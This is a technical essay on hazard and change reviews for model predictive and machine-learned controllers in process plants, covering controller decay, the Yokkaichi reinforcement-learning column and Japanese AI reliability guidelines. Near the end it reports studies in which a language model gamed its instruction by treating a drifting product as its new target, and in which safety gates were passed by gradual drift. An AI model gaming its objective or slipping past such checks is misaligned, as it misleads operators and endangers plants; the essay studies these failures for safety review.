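The best-known figures on decay are twenty years old. In 2006 the Oil & Gas Journal quoted an average uptime of 86% from a Shell survey of advanced control and 77% from a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon. It said that controllers commonly delivered only half their original value within three years, and described four typical histories:

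| Share of controllers | What happens | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | Fail within months | Not stated |
| 40% | Fail within about three years | Inadequate support, no monitoring |
| 25% | Continue with reduced benefits | Good support, no monitoring |
| 10% | Deliver increased benefits | Adequate support and online monitoring |

The article doesn't explain how these shares were counted, and its second part was to present a monitoring product, so they are best treated as a guess based on experience. They also fit poorly with the uptime figures, unless the surveys left out abandoned controllers or "fail" includes controllers that stay on but achieve little.

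No recent survey of similar standing seems to be public. McKinsey's undated *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* reports that some companies have fewer than 10% of their installed controllers active or optimised, but that describes the worst cases. PTQ's *ERTC 2025 Conference Newspaper* (2025) says that refiners still turn such tools off when they drift, but gives no percentage. Controllers can stay in use, though. Strand and Sagli reported service factors of 98 to 99% for controllers that Statoil maintained properly, and estimated that ten medium-sized ones took about 20% of one engineer's time.

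Even 86% is low for a hazard review, because it means operators run the unit by hand for 51 days a year. At 77%, they do so for 84 days. The review has to cover the plant under the controller, under manual operation, and during the change from one to the other.

A controller can also be partly off. Control Global's *Quicker plant testing and modeling* (2007) describes a controller commissioned in 2001 on the crude oil unit of Tesoro's Mandan refinery in North Dakota. It ran for about a year, until changes in the distillation section made its models inaccurate and operators turned most of it off, which left a different controller from the one that started up. On the invented column, a controller could show 100% uptime even if its pressure variable is still off after a transmitter repair.

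A simplified calculation shows how drift affects control. Let g be the true effect of steam on butane and m the effect in the model. If the column settles after each correction, the error that remains after n corrections is:

```
error after n corrections = starting error × (1 − g/m)ⁿ
```

Suppose a richer feed adds 0.25 points to the error. If steam has 60% of its modelled effect, the error falls to 0.10 points and then 0.04, so butane takes longer to return to its limit. If steam has 2.2 times its modelled effect, the error goes from 0.25 to −0.30 and then 0.36, and each swing is larger than the last. That could happen if the plant cut the feed by more than half, because each tonne of steam would then act on much less liquid. The same formula supports Harmse's preference for high guesses, since a large m makes the controller slow but steady.

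*Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) proposes software that measures how far a controller's performance has moved from an acceptable standard. It first retunes the controller and identifies a new model only if retuning fails. The monitoring would catch drift sooner, but retuning can change which limit the controller relaxes. Strand and Sagli chose not to automatically update inferentials built from laboratory results because of the possible pitfalls. Instead, an engineer routinely checked the inferentials' errors.

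### Changes after start-up

A plant cannot send every adjustment through management of change. Strand's cat cracker optimiser, for example, receives new prices every week. The plant can instead approve a range in advance, as the law already lets operators work within established parameters, but the team has to work out what the controller could do anywhere in that range. A change in one price could move the invented column from one hazard to the other. With steam as the only cost, the column runs at its butane limit. If recovered butane became worth more than the steam needed to boil it off, the controller would raise steam to 13.2 t/h and run at 950 kPa instead.

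The division below is an inference for the column.

| Item | Allowed in advance | Needs management of change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits | Operator limits inside the engineering limits | Engineering limits, clamps and ranking |
| Prices | Prices that keep the column at a limit the team has reviewed | A price or objective that moves it to another limit |
| Tuning | Weights within a range tested in simulation | Weights outside that range, and faster rate limits |
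| Variables | Dropping a noncritical variable for one shift | Adding or removing one, or leaving it off for longer |
| Model | Nothing | Every new or altered model |
| Plant | Feeds similar to those in the step test | New feeds or equipment, and major retuning of a basic loop |

Retuning a basic loop is easy to overlook because it happens outside the predictive controller. Darby and colleagues note that the affected models have to change if retuning significantly changes the loop's behaviour. Boder mentions tools that repeat part of a step test when a model drifts. These tools also need approval, with limits on when they may move the plant.

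Passwords help enforce the table. Statoil's software had four user levels. The lowest could only look at trends, operators could change limits and activate variables, application managers could also tune, and the highest level could do everything. The software also let engineers change a model while the controller was running. Passwords could limit who made such changes, but could not show whether anyone had reviewed them.

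### Revalidation and Delta HAZOP

Changes that are acceptable separately can add up to something nobody would have approved. In the frozen-analyser example, the controller cut steam by 0.1 t/h a minute until the freeze test acted after 20 minutes. One engineer might later allow cuts of 0.15 t/h a minute to improve control, and another might extend the freeze test to 25 minutes because it keeps tripping on calm days.

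| Setting | Butane when the test acts |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 1.30% |
| Longer freeze test only | 1.43% |
| Faster cuts only | 1.55% |
| Both | 1.74% |

In a delta HAZOP, the team looks for this kind of accumulation. The IChemE Safety Centre developed its guidance partly because repeated HAZOPs of the same unit tend to find less after two or three cycles. The team gathers records made since the last study and asks which of that study's assumptions no longer hold. If a safety device was expected to act once a year and now acts once a month, something has changed even if no form records it. The team also looks for changes that bypassed management of change, temporary changes that are still open, overrides, and altered displays that make an upset harder to diagnose.

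Besides requiring a good earlier HAZOP, the centre considers the method unsuitable if important actions from the last study are still open, the drawings don't match the plant, or there has been a significant incident or near miss. It also considers the method unsuitable for a unit whose last study combined HAZOP with layer of protection analysis.

The earlier HAZOP has to reflect operating experience. A new predictive controller's control HAZOP took place before the controller had adjusted anything on the column, so it was a design study of the controller even if the column is old. The first revalidation should therefore be another full control HAZOP, with operators who have used the controller for some years. The second revalidation could be a Delta HAZOP. The centre's guidance does not discuss predictive controllers, so this is an interpretation.

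The five-year review interval in US law is long for a system that may lose half its value within three years. McKinsey treats the lack of a yearly review of logic or setpoints as a warning sign. A yearly check of the records would be enough for most controllers, with an earlier study if the records show large differences.

### Records for an auditor

An auditor needs to know whether the controller now running is the one that the team reviewed. These records would answer most of that question:

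| Record | Sign that the review is out of date |
| --- | --- |
| Today's models, weights, ranks and limits beside the reviewed copy | A difference with no change form |
| Limits that operators have moved, with dates | The same limit has been away from its documented value for months |
| Hours that each variable was off | The controller shows 99% uptime and the pressure variable 60% |
| Alarms, trips and limits the controller gave up | More than the review assumed |
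| Training list beside the shift roster | Someone on the panel is missing from the list |
| Actions from the review | An action is open after the stage that depended on it |

Plants can produce some of these records with little effort. Statoil's software had a menu button that generated a document of all current models and tuning. Vargan and colleagues' program compares the limits that matter at one operating point with the documented limits in about seven seconds. Running this comparison for every limit would give an auditor the second record in the table.

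## How plants have put learned controllers into service

A plant that runs a learned controller could give an auditor the same records, but an outsider has to rely mostly on what vendors publish. The best-documented case is a distillation column at Yokkaichi, Japan, where a program from Yokogawa, a control-system supplier, has operated two valves since 2022. Yokogawa and the plant's owner have described their tests at some length, but no hazard study of the controller appears to be public.

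### Three designs

*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between using machine learning to supply the plant model for an ordinary controller and using it to replace the controller itself. In a third design, the program only suggests settings and an operator decides whether to use them.

On the invented column, a learned model would replace the line that relates butane to steam and reflux, and the team could still review the limits, ranking and clamps. A learned rule would compute a steam flow directly from the readings, with no gain matrix to inspect. An adviser would display 10.4 t/h for someone to type in.

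Liu and Sharma, in *Model-Predictive Control of Polyolefin Processes*, teach a version of the first design for a polypropylene plant. They use a bounded derivative network, a relative of the neural network in which engineers can bound the gains. For the invented column, such a bound could make the model always predict less butane when steam increases, whatever the training data suggested. But the chapter is a training workshop and doesn't report a start-up.

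### The Yokkaichi column

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR owned it until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials owns it now. Staff had tried to automate two of its valves with ordinary control loops and with predictive control, but neither method worked, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. Operators therefore adjusted both valves by hand about every 15 minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. None of the published accounts mentions a hazard review of the earlier predictive control attempt.

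Yokogawa's program uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and learns which ones earn the best score. It practised on a simulator. *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a Chemical Processing article by a Yokogawa vice president, reports that it needed about 30 trials. Engineers then ran the program on past data and live data. In the past data, they looked at what it did when problems had occurred. According to Yokogawa (2022), they also checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions.

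For the next six months, operators typed the suggestions they accepted into the control system. The source is Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored report of a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials. The sequence resembles the staged commissioning of a predictive controller, but with a much longer advisory stage. Unlike a trial with disconnected outputs, it let the team see the combined effect of a series of moves, because the column responded to the suggestions operators entered. The team could not see the effect of suggestions the operators rejected.

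The program took direct control on 17 January 2022. Yokogawa and JSR had agreed that success meant running for at least 30 days, and it ran for 35, until a scheduled shutdown. The companies reported no manual takeover and no off-specification product. But a member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that operators had phoned several times to ask if it was OK to stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators had the power to stop it, so a hazard team would want to know why they felt they had to ask.

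The trial resumed after the shutdown. After nearly a year of operation, Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced the controller's formal adoption (Yokogawa, 2023). Outdoor temperatures had varied by about 40°C during that time. Steam use was 40% lower than under manual control, although according to a footnote, the comparison is with the steam previously used to hold the level. By 2026 the program had run for more than four years without model-related problems, according to Sakura.

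Four years is a good record for a new kind of controller, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. If the program has had no dangerous failure in that time, the rule of three used earlier gives:

```
dangerous failures a year ≤ 3 / years without one

35 days:    3 / 0.096 = 31 a year
4 years:    3 / 4     = 0.75 a year
```

Analysts usually assume about 0.1 dangerous failures a year for an ordinary control loop. A learned controller running one column would need 30 years without a dangerous failure to support that figure. A single predictive controller would need just as long, but the industry has thousands of them, so their years of operation could be combined.

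### Going back to manual

The staff Yokogawa interviewed said they had no worries about the AI, because the plant has safety instrumentation and they could stop the program and return to normal operation. On this column, normal operation means setting two valves by hand every 15 minutes. The AI has set them for four years, so the operators have missed about 140,000 chances to practise.

The level also makes the handover more urgent than on the invented debutaniser, where butane settles at a new value if the controller stops. Liu and Sharma class the level in a vessel as an integrating variable, which keeps moving for as long as the flows in and out differ:

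```
rate of level change = (flow in − flow out) / cross-section
```

Suppose the bottom of a column has a cross-section of 4 m², and 1 m³/h more is flowing in than out when the program stops. If the valves hold their last positions, the level rises by 0.25 m an hour. On a gauge spanning 3 m, that is 5% of the span in 36 minutes. These figures are invented, but the Yokkaichi controller does work to a range of 5% either side of its target. Holding the last valve positions is therefore only a short-term fallback. Neither company has published what the valves do when the program stops.

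Yokogawa says the same control model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, but its case study reports that a new version with higher stability started in April 2022, after the shutdown. Both could be true if the old model would have worked and the engineers preferred a better one. Either way, the controller that has run for four years is not quite the one that passed the 35-day test.

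The table sets what the companies have published beside the steps of a predictive control review.

| Review step | Published for Yokkaichi | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard study | JSR evaluated the safety of the AI control system | Method, team and findings |
| Limits | Level within 5% of target, and rule-based limits on the program | Values of the rule-based limits, and which limit gives way |
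| Bad inputs | Nothing specific | Response to a frozen level reading |
| Loss of the controller | A planned response to malfunctions, and operators can stop the program | The response itself |
| Credit as a safeguard | Sakura calls the AI one layer of a broader safety system; alarms and interlocks stay in service | Whether any risk estimate counts it |
| Commissioning | Simulator, past data, live data, six months of advice, direct control | Who could stop each stage |
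| Later changes | New model in April 2022, with another in development | Any management of change record |

So the companies took several of the same steps, but there is no evidence that they got the idea from a predictive control review. They mostly list safety features and tests. Only one item on their list, JSR's safety evaluation, could be a hazard review, and the companies give no details of it.

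### Other projects

Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes published something closer to a review, the *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), which includes the Yokkaichi column among its seven cases. It requires the program's output to stay within the equipment's safe operating specifications and to remain accurate under various conditions. But the version it describes only made suggestions, and an operator judged each one. Ten months later, the program was moving the valves itself. No revised assessment appears to be public, although removing the operator's check is probably the project's largest change to the hazards.

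The same summary covers a system by the oil company ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks that was designed to write to the plant directly. It is closest to the first design because it learns from past data to predict product properties and flows, then calculates the best settings. It also has to report when the plant is outside the range of conditions it was trained on. This safeguard is useful if it works, so the assessment requires a limit on how often the program wrongly reports that conditions are within that range. One expected benefit is that fewer people could run the plant, but this would also leave fewer people to take over when the program reports unfamiliar conditions.

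The engineering company Chiyoda developed an adviser for switching a refinery from one crude oil to another. An experienced operator makes the switch about once every three days, adjusting more than ten parameters over half a day. A mistake can damage equipment. An adviser seems sensible for this task because the plant changes quickly during the switch and the operator is already at the panel.

Outside the process industry, Google's data centres were an early example of a learned model with direct control of cooling. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described the system in a 2018 post, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and the program chose among those that met its safety constraints. Like the Yokkaichi program, it had at first only recommended actions.

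Yokogawa also announced in 2025 that several of its learned controllers were in use for acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia.

| Project | Limits and fallback | Reported results | Public hazard review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ENEOS and Preferred Networks | Output limited to a safe range; interlocks and safety valves | None in the 2021 summary | Official reliability summary, no HAZOP |
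| Chiyoda crude switching | Operator decides | None in the official account | None found |
| Google cooling | Local control system checks each instruction; operators can return to the old rules | Energy savings of about 30% | Safety features only |
| Aramco Fadhili | Not established | Lower use of energy and chemicals | None found |

### What Japan's guidelines ask for

Plant owners told the Japanese ministries that they would leave only non-critical equipment to AI until someone could assess the AI's reliability. In response, the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes issued its *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), which give HAZOP a definite role. According to the Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, clarifying that role was one of the main reasons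 for the second edition. The managers who led the Yokkaichi project at JSR and Yokogawa had both served on the committee that wrote the guidelines. They presumably knew the guidelines well, so the project is a poor test of whether other companies can follow them.

A team using the guidelines first decides whether the plant's safety systems need a new assessment under functional safety standards such as IEC 61511. The team can skip the assessment if a HAZOP has found no dangerous scenarios, if the learned program neither causes nor spreads any that were found, or if other safety systems already proven to those standards keep the plant safe whatever the program does.

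A learned controller on the invented column would not qualify for the HAZOP exemption, because a frozen analyser could make it send butane to the tank. The pressure trip might justify the other exemption for high pressure, but no similar safeguard keeps butane out of the tank, so the team would need the full assessment. This example applies the guidelines to invented figures and does not come from the ministries.

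The assessment assigns the learned program a safety integrity level from 1 to 4, or no level. The guidelines prohibit level 2 or higher for a learned component, so a team that gets such a result has to redesign the system and start again. For the column, the redesign might add a second butane analyser that diverts the product automatically. Level 1 corresponds to failing between one time in ten and one time in a hundred, so in principle a learned program could be credited with reducing risk by more than the factor of 10 allowed for an ordinary control system. In practice, it would also have to conform to the functional safety standards, and according to the guidelines, meeting their own top level is not enough.

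If the team can skip the full assessment, it uses a simpler table based on how bad the harm could be and whether a person could prevent it, so Yokkaichi's move from advice to direct control can affect the result. The table gives a level of 0, 0.1 or 0.2, and a higher level requires, among other things, more varied training data. The team can reduce the level by one step if there is an "external safety mechanism", meaning conventional software or hardware that limits or overrides the program's output. The column's steam clamp might count as one if engineers had designed it to the required standard. But butane can reach 2.0% while the steam stays within the clamp's range, so the clamp would not justify the reduction for that hazard.

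The guidelines leave a lot to the rest of the review. They cover misjudgements by the learned component, but not failures of the computer that runs it, other software, operating procedures or cybersecurity. They require change management when a learned component alters equipment or procedures, but don't describe how to do it. They also have reviewers assess each learned component separately, which could miss a conflict like the one between the column's controller and the feed heater's.

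The guidelines for programs that detect early signs of abnormality warn that sunlight and wind have a large effect on learned components in chemical plants. Removing or modifying neighbouring equipment could therefore upset a program even if nobody touches the equipment it monitors. The same caution seems reasonable for a learned controller on an outdoor column. An ordinary review could easily miss this risk, because a management of change form for demolishing a nearby building would probably not mention the controller.

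### Newer guidance

The plant guidelines take their structure from the first edition of a general quality guideline by Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). AIST has since published a third edition, whose English version is *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2023). The ministries based their ban on level 2 on international discussions as of March 2021, so a team should check it against later work such as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). That document is a technical report, which informs engineers but does not set requirements. In March 2026, Japan also issued version 1.2 of its AI Guidelines for Business, which apply to AI in general. The OECD's policy navigator describes them as unified principles to help businesses recognise risks and take voluntary measures.

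In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with Australian and other allied agencies, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment, so the document covers refineries as well as power grids and water systems. It tells operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether each use is justified, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe way for the system to fail. A predictive control review would already cover most of this. But the agencies are mainly concerned with security, so a plant would still need a HAZOP or a similar study to find the process hazards.

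## Which review steps carry over to learned controllers

A HAZOP of a learned controller can reuse much of a review done for model predictive control, because many of that review's steps concern the plant and the equipment around the controller. How much carries over depends on whether machine learning supplied only the plant model or the whole decision rule. Nobody appears to have published a step-by-step comparison, so these conclusions are inferences.

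| Review step | Learned plant model | Learned rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deciding on a review | Holds | Holds |
| Team and documents | Added work: training data | Added work: training data and reward |
| Clamps, alarms and trips | Holds | Holds |
| Limits and ranking inside the controller | Holds | Fails |
| Gain checks | Added work | Fails |
| Tests for bad inputs | Added work | Added work |
| Watchdog and fallback | Holds | Holds |
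| No credit as a safeguard | Holds | Holds |
| Staged start-up | Holds | Added work |
| Approving later changes | Added work | Added work |

"Fails" means that the step has nothing to work on, so the team needs a different check.

### Protections outside the controller

Clamps, watchdogs and fallback settings act from the base control system, so they work in the same way whatever program writes the setpoints. The worst butane level that the invented column's clamps allow is an example:

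```
highest butane = 0.8 + 0.25 × (12 − 8) + 0.02 × (60 − 50)
               = 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.2
               = 2.0%
```

The calculation depends only on how the column responds to steam and reflux, so butane reaches 2.0% at those flows whether an operator, a predictive controller or a neural network sets them.

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes a fuller set of outside checks on a test plant that dries air. A large language model may change the plant's setpoints, but ordinary code screens each command by checking whether the model may write to that setpoint, whether the value is in range and whether a person has recently made a change. The code also limits the size of each step, the change per hour and the cumulative change, and enforces a wait between changes.

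An hourly limit on steam changes would have slowed the controller's response to the frozen analyser, when it cut steam from 12 to 8 t/h in 40 minutes. With a limit of 1 t/h in any hour, the same reduction would have taken more than three hours. But the limit would also stop the controller from cutting steam quickly when pressure rises, so the engineer would have to exempt cuts made for that reason.

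Some of the column's other protections were part of the predictive controller, including the rate limit of 0.2 t/h per minute, the operator limits and both pressure limits. If a learned rule replaces the controller, engineers have to rebuild these protections in the base control system.

The fallback also needs as much thought for a learned controller as for model predictive control. *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) recounts an accident at a computer-controlled batch reactor in England. The computer was programmed to hold its outputs and sound an alarm if it detected any fault. Just after catalyst entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. Every component worked as specified, but the computer held the water at a low rate,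 so the reactor overheated and the relief valve discharged the contents into the air.

For the predictive controller, the team could base a fallback on the normal target of 10.4 t/h of steam and 40 t/h of reflux. A learned rule might stop with the steam and reflux flows anywhere within the clamps. A fallback of 12 t/h of steam keeps butane at or below 1.0% at every permitted reflux flow, but in hot weather it brings the pressure to the 1,000 kPa alarm.

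### Counting the corners

The clamps limit how far any controller can go, but the team could also use the gain matrix to predict which way the predictive controller would move steam and reflux. If the butane reading sticks low, that controller ends at 8 t/h of steam and 40 t/h of reflux, with 1.6% butane. It doesn't raise reflux because that would bring butane closer to its limit. A learned rule might also raise reflux, so the team has to plan for 2.0% butane.

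| Steam | Reflux | Butane | Pressure | Pressure in hot weather |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 t/h | 40 t/h | 1.6% | 820 kPa | 900 kPa |
| 8 t/h | 60 t/h | 2.0% | 820 kPa | 900 kPa |
| 14 t/h | 40 t/h | 0.1% | 970 kPa | 1,050 kPa |
| 14 t/h | 60 t/h | 0.5% | 970 kPa | 1,050 kPa |

Two manipulated variables have four corners, and each extra variable doubles the number. Ten variables have 1,024 corners and twenty have 1,048,576. At ten minutes a corner, a team would take about 171 hours to review ten variables and about twenty years, working day and night, to review twenty.

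For a hazard that the team can calculate, it can find the worst corner by working out which direction of each variable makes the hazard worse. Less steam always raises the column's butane, and so does more reflux, so the worst corner combines low steam with high reflux. With twenty variables, the team makes twenty such choices for each hazard instead of checking a million corners. This method requires the plant's gains, which a step test can supply even if the controller never uses them. It doesn't help with a hazard that nobody has included in the gain matrix.

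Checking only the corners can also miss the worst point. For example, neither pure fuel nor pure air can burn, but many mixtures of the two can. A team that checked only the two extremes would find no fire hazard.

Timing causes a different problem. Suppose that each extra tonne per hour of steam at first raises the column's pressure by 40 kPa, and that this rise settles to the usual 25 kPa as the condenser catches up. On a hot day, a jump from 8 to 14 t/h would take the pressure from 900 to 1,140 kPa and trip the column. The steady pressure at both corners is below the trip, so the hazard comes from the speed of the move. A rate limit in the base control system would prevent it.

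A series of slow moves can also together cause a trip. In *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, AI models supervised a simulated chemical plant by changing setpoints, switching on prepared control loops or starting approved procedures. A checker compared each proposed move with fixed limits and usually simulated its effects six hours ahead, starting from the plant's exact state. Three of the 156 supervised runs ended in a trip, although every move that reached the plant had passed the checks. In one of these runs, the ordinary control loops could have handled the disturbance alone. The model made five moves between hours 4 and 9.6, and by hour 16.5 a vessel had drained to its trip level.

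### Checking what happens between the corners

A team can simulate the learned controller and the plant together for a day or more, instead of testing one move at a time. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows why testing single moves is not enough. A language model chose the composition targets for a simulated 40-stage distillation column every five minutes, and a "gate" simulated each choice 30 minutes ahead to check it against nine constraints. In some runs the model let its target drift along with the disturbed product. The gate accepted the first steps of this drift because each was harmless by itself. It blocked later steps, but by then its fallback, the last target it had accepted, had drifted too. So although the gate reduced the error in the worst runs from 11.46 to 0.77, it did not return the column to its specification.

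In a larger set of runs, 534 of the gate's 590 blocks occurred because the product specification was exactly on a safety limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, all 50 runs stopped at the first step. The invented column would have the same problem, because its normal target is exactly 1.0% butane. Moving the target to 0.95% would leave a margin and use an extra 0.2 t/h of steam.

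Another option is to exclude the dangerous corners with a joint limit, such as the moving minimum that ties steam to reflux. With ordinary feed, no controller could then hold butane above 1.0%. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) proposes deriving such limits from operating history and reports better control than the historical operation in a simulated trial based on industrial data. But the invented column's operators kept it near 12 t/h of steam and 50 t/h of reflux, so limits based on their records would probably be cautious enough to rule out the more economical target.

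Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every reading in a range, instead of testing samples. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that calculates guaranteed bounds on an expression that may include both the controller and a model of the plant. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the program splits the range into smaller boxes and tries again, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown".

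For the column, formal verification might prove that the learned rule asks for more steam whenever the butane reading is above 1.0%. That proof would be useful, but it wouldn't cover errors in the reading. If the analyser read 0.2 percentage points low, butane could reach 1.2% before the rule had to respond. Network size also limits what can be proved. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), a robotics paper, puts the practical limit for proofs about a system's future path at networks with hundreds of neurons. A neural network for a distillation column might be small enough, but a language model would not.

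### Gain checks without a gain matrix

A linear model has one gain for each pair of variables, but a neural network's gain can change with every reading. It can also have the wrong sign if engineers train the model on ordinary operating records. On the invented column, suppose operators respond to a rich feed by adding 0.8 t/h of steam:

```
effect of the rich feed      = +0.25 points of butane
effect of the extra steam    = 0.8 × −0.25 = −0.20 points
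what the records show        = steam up 0.8 t/h, butane up 0.05 points
gain learned from records    = 0.05 / 0.8 = +0.06 points per t/h
true gain                    = −0.25 points per t/h
```

Steam appears to raise butane in the records. A controller that learned this relationship would respond to high butane by cutting steam, which would raise butane further, and it would keep cutting steam until it reached the clamp.

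*Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (2026) demonstrates the error in a loop with two variables, where one variable's true effect on the other is +1. An ordinary fit to operating data gave an estimate of −0.125. Adding deliberate test moves and using them in the calculation gave 0.990. The example is not a process plant, but the same problem arises in any plant whose operators respond to disturbances. This result is a good reason to run the step test even when a project has years of operating records.

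Liu and Sharma's gain bounds can keep the direction of each effect correct. The software also plots the gain across each input's range, so a team could review the plots instead of a matrix. In their polypropylene example, lowering the maximum gain from 10,000 to 100 cut the model's error in melt index, a measure of how easily the plastic flows, from 0.022 to 0.010. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses a network whose weights all act as positive numbers, so its output can never fall when an input rises. Such constraints are wrong for a process whose gain really changes sign, such as one at Dow that Liu and Sharma cite.

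A predictive controller may exploit small errors in a learned model. *A tutorial overview of model predictive control for continuous crystallization* (2025) recommends penalising changes to the inputs to discourage this.

A learned rule has no plant gains to inspect, so the team has to test its responses, for example by raising the butane reading by 0.1 points and checking that the steam request rises. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the column's four variables takes 10,000 tests, which a computer can finish quickly. With twenty variables it would take 10²⁰ tests, so the team could test only a sample.

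*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* avoids some of that work with a controller that always responds in a known direction. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) also builds the output limits into the formula, which for the column's steam would be:

```
steam = 11 + 3 × tanh(network output)
```

The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so the request stays between 8 and 14 t/h. The plant should still keep its separate clamp, because a software fault could bypass the formula.

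The step-test model remains useful even if a learned rule makes the decisions. The rule makes no forecasts, so engineers can't compare forecasts with readings during start-up or set an alarm on prediction error. They can do both by running the step-test model alongside the rule.

### Readings that are valid but unfamiliar

*Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a review, describes learned models as effective within their training data and fragile outside it. Range tests don't show whether a model is inside or outside that data. Suppose engineers trained the column's controller on data from October to May. The data include 10 t/h of steam and 950 kPa, but never both together, because in cool weather 10 t/h gives about 870 kPa. In summer the two coincide. If pressure has a standard deviation of 5 kPa around its expected value, the summer reading is 16 standard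 deviations from that value, although each instrument is accurate and within range.

*Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* tests a related case, in which demand moved into a range missing from the model's original data. The monitoring software, which used 35 days of acceptable operation as its standard, detected the change and adjusted the controller. After eight days, the controller's behaviour was consistently back within that standard. An eight-day delay may be acceptable for a loss of efficiency. The column has no trip for butane, however, so an unfamiliar combination of readings should first trigger the fallback, and engineers can adjust the controller afterwards.

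A network can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (2025) uses two kinds of network that do this and passes their estimates to the predictive controller. On the column, the controller could keep a wider margin below 1.0% butane when uncertainty is high. The team would have to test whether the estimate rises on unfamiliar days.

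### Missing inputs

A typical neural network needs a number for every input, so a missing reading has to be filled in. If the column's software enters zero for butane, the rule acts as if butane were a full percentage point below the limit. If the software repeats the last value, the effect is the same as a frozen analyser. Even if it enters the average value of 0.8%, the rule will act as if the product were good, however bad the real product becomes.

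The closest experiment, in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy*, involves a design omission. The AI model received a regular summary of the plant's condition, which at first gave the target and the measured value for product composition but not the difference between them. In three runs with a large change of target, the model did not respond, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary included the difference, the error fell to 0.2 points. So a controller may fail to act on information its inputs already contain, and the team has to review how engineers prepare the inputs as well as which inputs they include.

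No sensor failed in those runs, and no recent process-control experiment appears to have removed live readings from a learned controller one by one. Learned models often start with unusually clean data. For example, *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (2026) acknowledges that its synthetic data lack sensor drift and measurement gaps, and calls for validation on real plant data before deployment.

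A team can run the missing experiment in simulation by removing each input and then each pair of inputs. A controller with twenty inputs would need 210 runs for each starting condition. The base control system's existing tests can detect most missing inputs and return control to that system, which is simpler than training the controller to handle them.

### Rewards in place of a ranking

A ranked list shows which limit gives way first. A reward combines everything into one score, and the controller learns whatever behaviour earns the most. Suppose the column's reward charges one point for each tonne per hour of steam and adds a penalty for butane above 1.0%:

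```
cost = steam + W × (excess butane / 0.1)²
```

Each 0.1 points of excess butane saves 0.4 t/h of steam, so the optimal excess is 0.02/W points. The controller settles at 1.02% butane when W is 1 and at 1.20% when W is 0.1. A small enough violation adds almost no penalty, so the steam saving always outweighs it. The predictive controller also had a soft butane limit, but it chose its steady target from within the limits.

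Real rewards can be just as hard to interpret. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a controller for a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The reward penalises the square of the valve opening with a weight of 1 and the square of the concentration error with a weight of 1,000,000, so an error of 0.001 carries the same penalty as a fully open valve. The learned controller's average score was −0.84, compared with −3.23 for real-time optimisation. The controller reads two temperatures, but the reward contains no temperature limit, so a good score is no evidence that the reactor stayed cool.

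*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) distinguishes between satisfying a limit on average and satisfying it at every step. Process plants usually need limits to hold at every step, during training as well as afterwards, but standard methods for constrained learning mostly address average limits. Under an average limit, butane on the column could average 0.95% while sometimes reaching 1.2%.

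Instructions to a language model raise the same problem. Rosenthal's model was instructed to minimise a measure of control error. In six of ten runs, it responded to a disturbance by treating the drifting product as the new target, which made the error look small. One clarifying instruction reduced this to none of ten. The fix was easy once someone had seen the failure, but a reader could easily have missed the ambiguity in the original instruction.

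For a learned controller, the hazard team needs to see the reward and a table of what the controller does when limits conflict. On the column, engineers could simulate the controller in hot weather with the 0.4% butane specification and record which limit it breaks. Better still, they could keep the safety limits out of the reward and enforce them outside the controller.

### Retraining as a change

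Any new model already needed approval under management of change, and learned controllers are likely to need new models often. Himmel and colleagues note that historical data stop representing a plant as equipment ages, fouls or changes. They count easy retraining among the advantages of machine learning, but a review team may see it as a drawback.

The monitoring software described above needed a new model in only one of its three test cases. In the other two, adjusting the controller was enough. A plant could let the software adjust the controller within an approved range but require a person to approve any new model. The plant would need to test the range, because on the column even a small adjustment could change how far butane goes over its limit.

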